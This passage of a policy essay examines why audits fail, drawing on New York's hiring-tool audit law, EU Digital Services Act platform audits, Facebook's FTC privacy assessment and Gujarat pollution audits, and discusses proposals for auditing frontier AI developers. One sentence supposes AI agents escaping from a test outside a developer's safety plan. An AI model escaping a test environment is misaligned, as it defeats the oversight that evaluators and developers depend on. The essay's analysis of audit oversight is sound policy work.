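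The regulator, DCWP, caught few of these problems. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises a December 2025 review by the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies. DCWP had found one problem when it checked 32 companies' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems among the same 32. DCWP relied on complaints to discover violations, but 75% of the Comptroller's test complaint calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. DCWP also had not used its enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office about possible violations. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools where appropriate.

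Some of this is easy to fix. A law could require a company that claims an exemption to file its reasons with the regulator, which would at least let outsiders count the exemptions. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public register of audits, so that employers cannot quietly replace a bad one. AI law needs similar rules, since the European Code of Practice lets a developer skip outside evaluators if it judges a new model similarly safe to an earlier one.

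### Auditors without a standard

The DSA leaves very large platforms much less room to avoid their yearly audit. When the accountancy firm EY audited Facebook, it wrote that the company had cooperated fully and placed no limits on its work. EY still reached no conclusion on 14 provisions of the law, including the main duties to assess and reduce risks to society, according to *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025).

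EY withheld its opinion because the European Commission was investigating Facebook over these provisions and might have evidence that EY had not seen. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, traces this practice to advice from an industry group whose members include the largest audit firms. In the first round, the auditors of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and AliExpress all withheld an opinion on the risk duties for this reason, so the public learned least from the audits where the regulator had the most concerns.

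An auditor has some reason for caution, because a clean opinion could embarrass it or lead to a lawsuit if the Commission later found a breach. But the auditor could still report what it had found and state what it had not seen. Holznagel finds nothing in the DSA that allows auditors to skip a duty because of an investigation. FTI Consulting, which audited X in the first round, reached conclusions despite an open investigation. It found, for example, that X claimed to have assessed the risks of its use of data but could not produce the assessment. X refused to carry out FTI's recommendations on risk and replaced FTI with BDO, a member of the industry group. BDO withheld its opinion on the duties under investigation.

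Even where auditors did reach a conclusion, they often lacked a standard of their own. EY's contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, excluded legal interpretation, so EY mostly copied the text of the law and added Facebook's definition of any vague term. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content. Facebook defined this as seven infringements in a year, after which it blocked the user for 24 hours. An auditor who accepts that threshold can check only whether Facebook follows its own rule. DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on the duty to let influencers label advertising and reports that auditors judged all eight compliant, even though the auditors interpreted the duty differently.

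Other faults could be found with a simple test. Very large platforms must offer users a feed that does not rely on profiling them. Campaigners complained that Facebook's version of this option did not stay switched on, which anyone with an account could check, but EY's report did not raise the problem. In its work on YouTube, EY expressly gave no opinion on the design or operation of the algorithms that decide which videos people see.

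KPMG, which has audited platforms itself, gives a more favorable account of the first round. It found that auditors mostly used either "substantive" tests, which in accountancy examine the underlying records or results directly, or a mixture of these and checks on internal controls. This does not contradict the critics, because an auditor can carefully test whether a platform meets a standard that the platform wrote.

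A lack of independence may also have played a part. Most of the work went to three large accountancy firms, many of which already had relationships with the platforms, according to Tech Policy Press' *5 things to know about the Digital Services Act's first risk assessments*. But a fully independent auditor would still have had to decide what "frequently" means. Holznagel wants auditors to interpret the law themselves and sees some disagreement between them as useful. For AI models, where experts disagree about how much risk is acceptable, it would be safer for the regulator to publish minimum tests and let auditors add to them. Otherwise, each developer could look for the auditor whose interpretation suits it best.

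### A scope that misses the danger

The accountancy firm PricewaterhouseCoopers was the outside assessor of Facebook's privacy controls under the company's 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). It concluded that, in the two years to February 2017, the controls worked well enough to give reasonable assurance that users' information was protected.

In December 2015, during that period, Facebook learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data an app had collected from Facebook users and their friends. Facebook later estimated that this affected up to 87 million people, whom it did not notify until 2018.

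The assessor had to judge a programme that Facebook had designed, and it could rely heavily on what Facebook's managers said. It did not have to trace what app developers had done with data they had already taken. A programme can have all the right procedures on paper while the most serious leak happens outside what they cover.

The assessor might have missed the leak even with a broader task, because the copied data was on other people's computers. But Facebook's staff knew about the leak and had asked for the data to be deleted. An assessor who had to ask Facebook for a list of every known misuse of data since the last visit would have had a good chance of hearing about it, unless Facebook lied. The 2019 settlement addressed the reliance on managers by requiring the assessor to gather its own evidence.

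An auditor who checks only whether an AI developer followed its published safety plan can miss risks the plan leaves out, even with complete access. The plan might cover released models but not agents that escape from a test. A list of every incident in the past year, including those the plan does not cover, would take the developer little effort to provide and could reveal more than a long review of documents.

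### Levels of assurance

Readers of an audit seldom know how much of it depends on the company's word. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to make this clear:

- *Level 1* corresponds to the best of current practice. It relies heavily on information from the company and mostly covers a particular system. The paper recommends it as a starting point for all advanced AI.
- *Level 2* involves more confidential information, less reliance on the company's statements and a review of risks across the whole company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the companies closest to the state of the art.
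- *Level 3* would require auditors to take fewer of the company's claims on trust and verify more of them directly.
- *Level 4* would allow auditors to rule out significant deception by the company.

Nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4, for technical and organisational reasons. The levels would still help now, because customers would know from a "level 1" label that a company could have misled its auditor. The evaluator who spent a month answering the company's question had unusually deep access, but the work would not reach level 2 because the evaluator did not examine the company's wider risks.

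A level describes how confident readers can be in a finding, but it does not guarantee that anybody will publish the finding or act on it. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore also proposes that auditors choose their own measures instead of confirming the company's, disclose their financial ties and observe waiting periods when they move between auditing and industry. Standard contracts would make it harder for companies to shop for a friendly auditor. Boards, and in some cases regulators, would receive the full report even if the public saw a shortened one.

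*Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since 2002. This body could set standards and withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The Gujarat results support rechecking auditors' work, but they also suggest that supervision may not be enough if companies keep choosing and paying their auditors. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013, well after the American body began work, that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives. *Frontier AI Auditing* recognises the problem and calls for urgent work on other ways of paying for audits, but does not require them for its first two levels. Several of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain from greater demand for audits, which is a reason to examine the payment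 question closely.

### Evaluators who cannot work on their own terms

An honest, well-paid evaluator may still lack the means to evaluate a system independently. Adan and colleagues distinguish *design authority*, the power to decide what to test and how to score it, from *infrastructure authority*, control over the models, computing power, data and money that the tests need.

An evaluator that can neither design tests nor run them often ends up supplying data or test questions for somebody else's study, as Kenya's institute did in 2025. One that can design tests but not run them has to wait for whoever owns the computers. An evaluator may also be able to run tests but depend on others to design them. Adan and colleagues give the EU AI Office as an example from the joint exercises of government AI institutes, and the evaluator with a month's access and one question was in the same position.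 This dependence matters for Article 92 of the AI Act, because the AI Office could win full access to a model and still rely on tests written by developers or foreign institutes.

Adan and colleagues also judge an evaluator's independence by whether it can choose what to test without the provider's approval and attack the system without risking its access. They treat a grant that the funder cannot withdraw at will as money the evaluator controls, but free credits from a technology company as only partly under its control. By that standard, METR's free use of OpenAI's models weakened its independence, even though METR accepted no payment.

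The framework draws on twelve African projects and three joint exercises, so it is better at identifying forms of dependence than at showing how common they are. It does not cover legal protection for evaluators or whether anyone acts on their findings. It implies that governments should give evaluators computing power and several years of funding along with a right of access. Money alone will not supply expertise quickly, and *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that smaller organisations form consortia to pool their knowledge of, for example, computer security and model testing.

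Regulators need expertise as well. Even if New York's auditors had done better work, DCWP might not have noticed the difference.

### Whether a poor audit is better than none

Defenders of audit laws reply that early audits are bound to be imperfect, but that auditors need practice to learn and companies may behave better when they expect scrutiny. *Frontier AI Auditing* argues that companies expecting an outside review may invest in safeguards earlier. It also points out that British and American government testers have found problems that developers fixed before release. But those testers worked directly with the models, so their success is weak evidence for audits that mainly review documents.

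Local Law 144 gives the reply some support. It created a market in which at least 11 firms have produced bias audits, and one employer told the researchers that it had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York to comply. Applicants may have gained from this, or the employer may have replaced the software with an equally biased human process that nobody audits. The DSA provides a better example, because a weak audit revealed that Facebook tolerated up to six infringements a year before it blocked a user, and critics can now argue that the threshold is too high.

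The evidence from Gujarat is less encouraging. Plants had been submitting audits since 1996, yet about 44% of the rechecked readings at plants under the ordinary rules were over the legal limit. The experiment had no group of plants without audits, so the old system may have prevented some pollution. But plants cut their pollution further once the audits became believable, so the unreliable audits had deterred much less pollution than they could have. Years of practice had not made auditors honest, because they already had the skill to report accurately but lacked a reason to do so.

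AI evaluators are short of skill, so the argument from learning is stronger for them, but it holds only if the audits give them practice at the skills they lack. Someone who spends a year checking that a company's documents match its policies will become good at checking documents but learn little about finding a hidden ability in a model.

A poor audit can also do harm because people may trust it. One seller of hiring software said its audit had ensured that biases did not influence its screening features, but the published version did not even give the number of applicants in each group. Facebook could point to a favourable assessment while it kept quiet about Cambridge Analytica. Without that assessment, the FTC might have asked more questions.

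On balance, a weak audit is worth having if the auditor states plainly what they did not test, someone independent rechecks a sample, and the law sets a date for raising the standard. Without these conditions, the audit mostly gives the company a certificate. In Illinois, the duty to commission audits begins in 2028, so the state has a year to decide who will recheck them.
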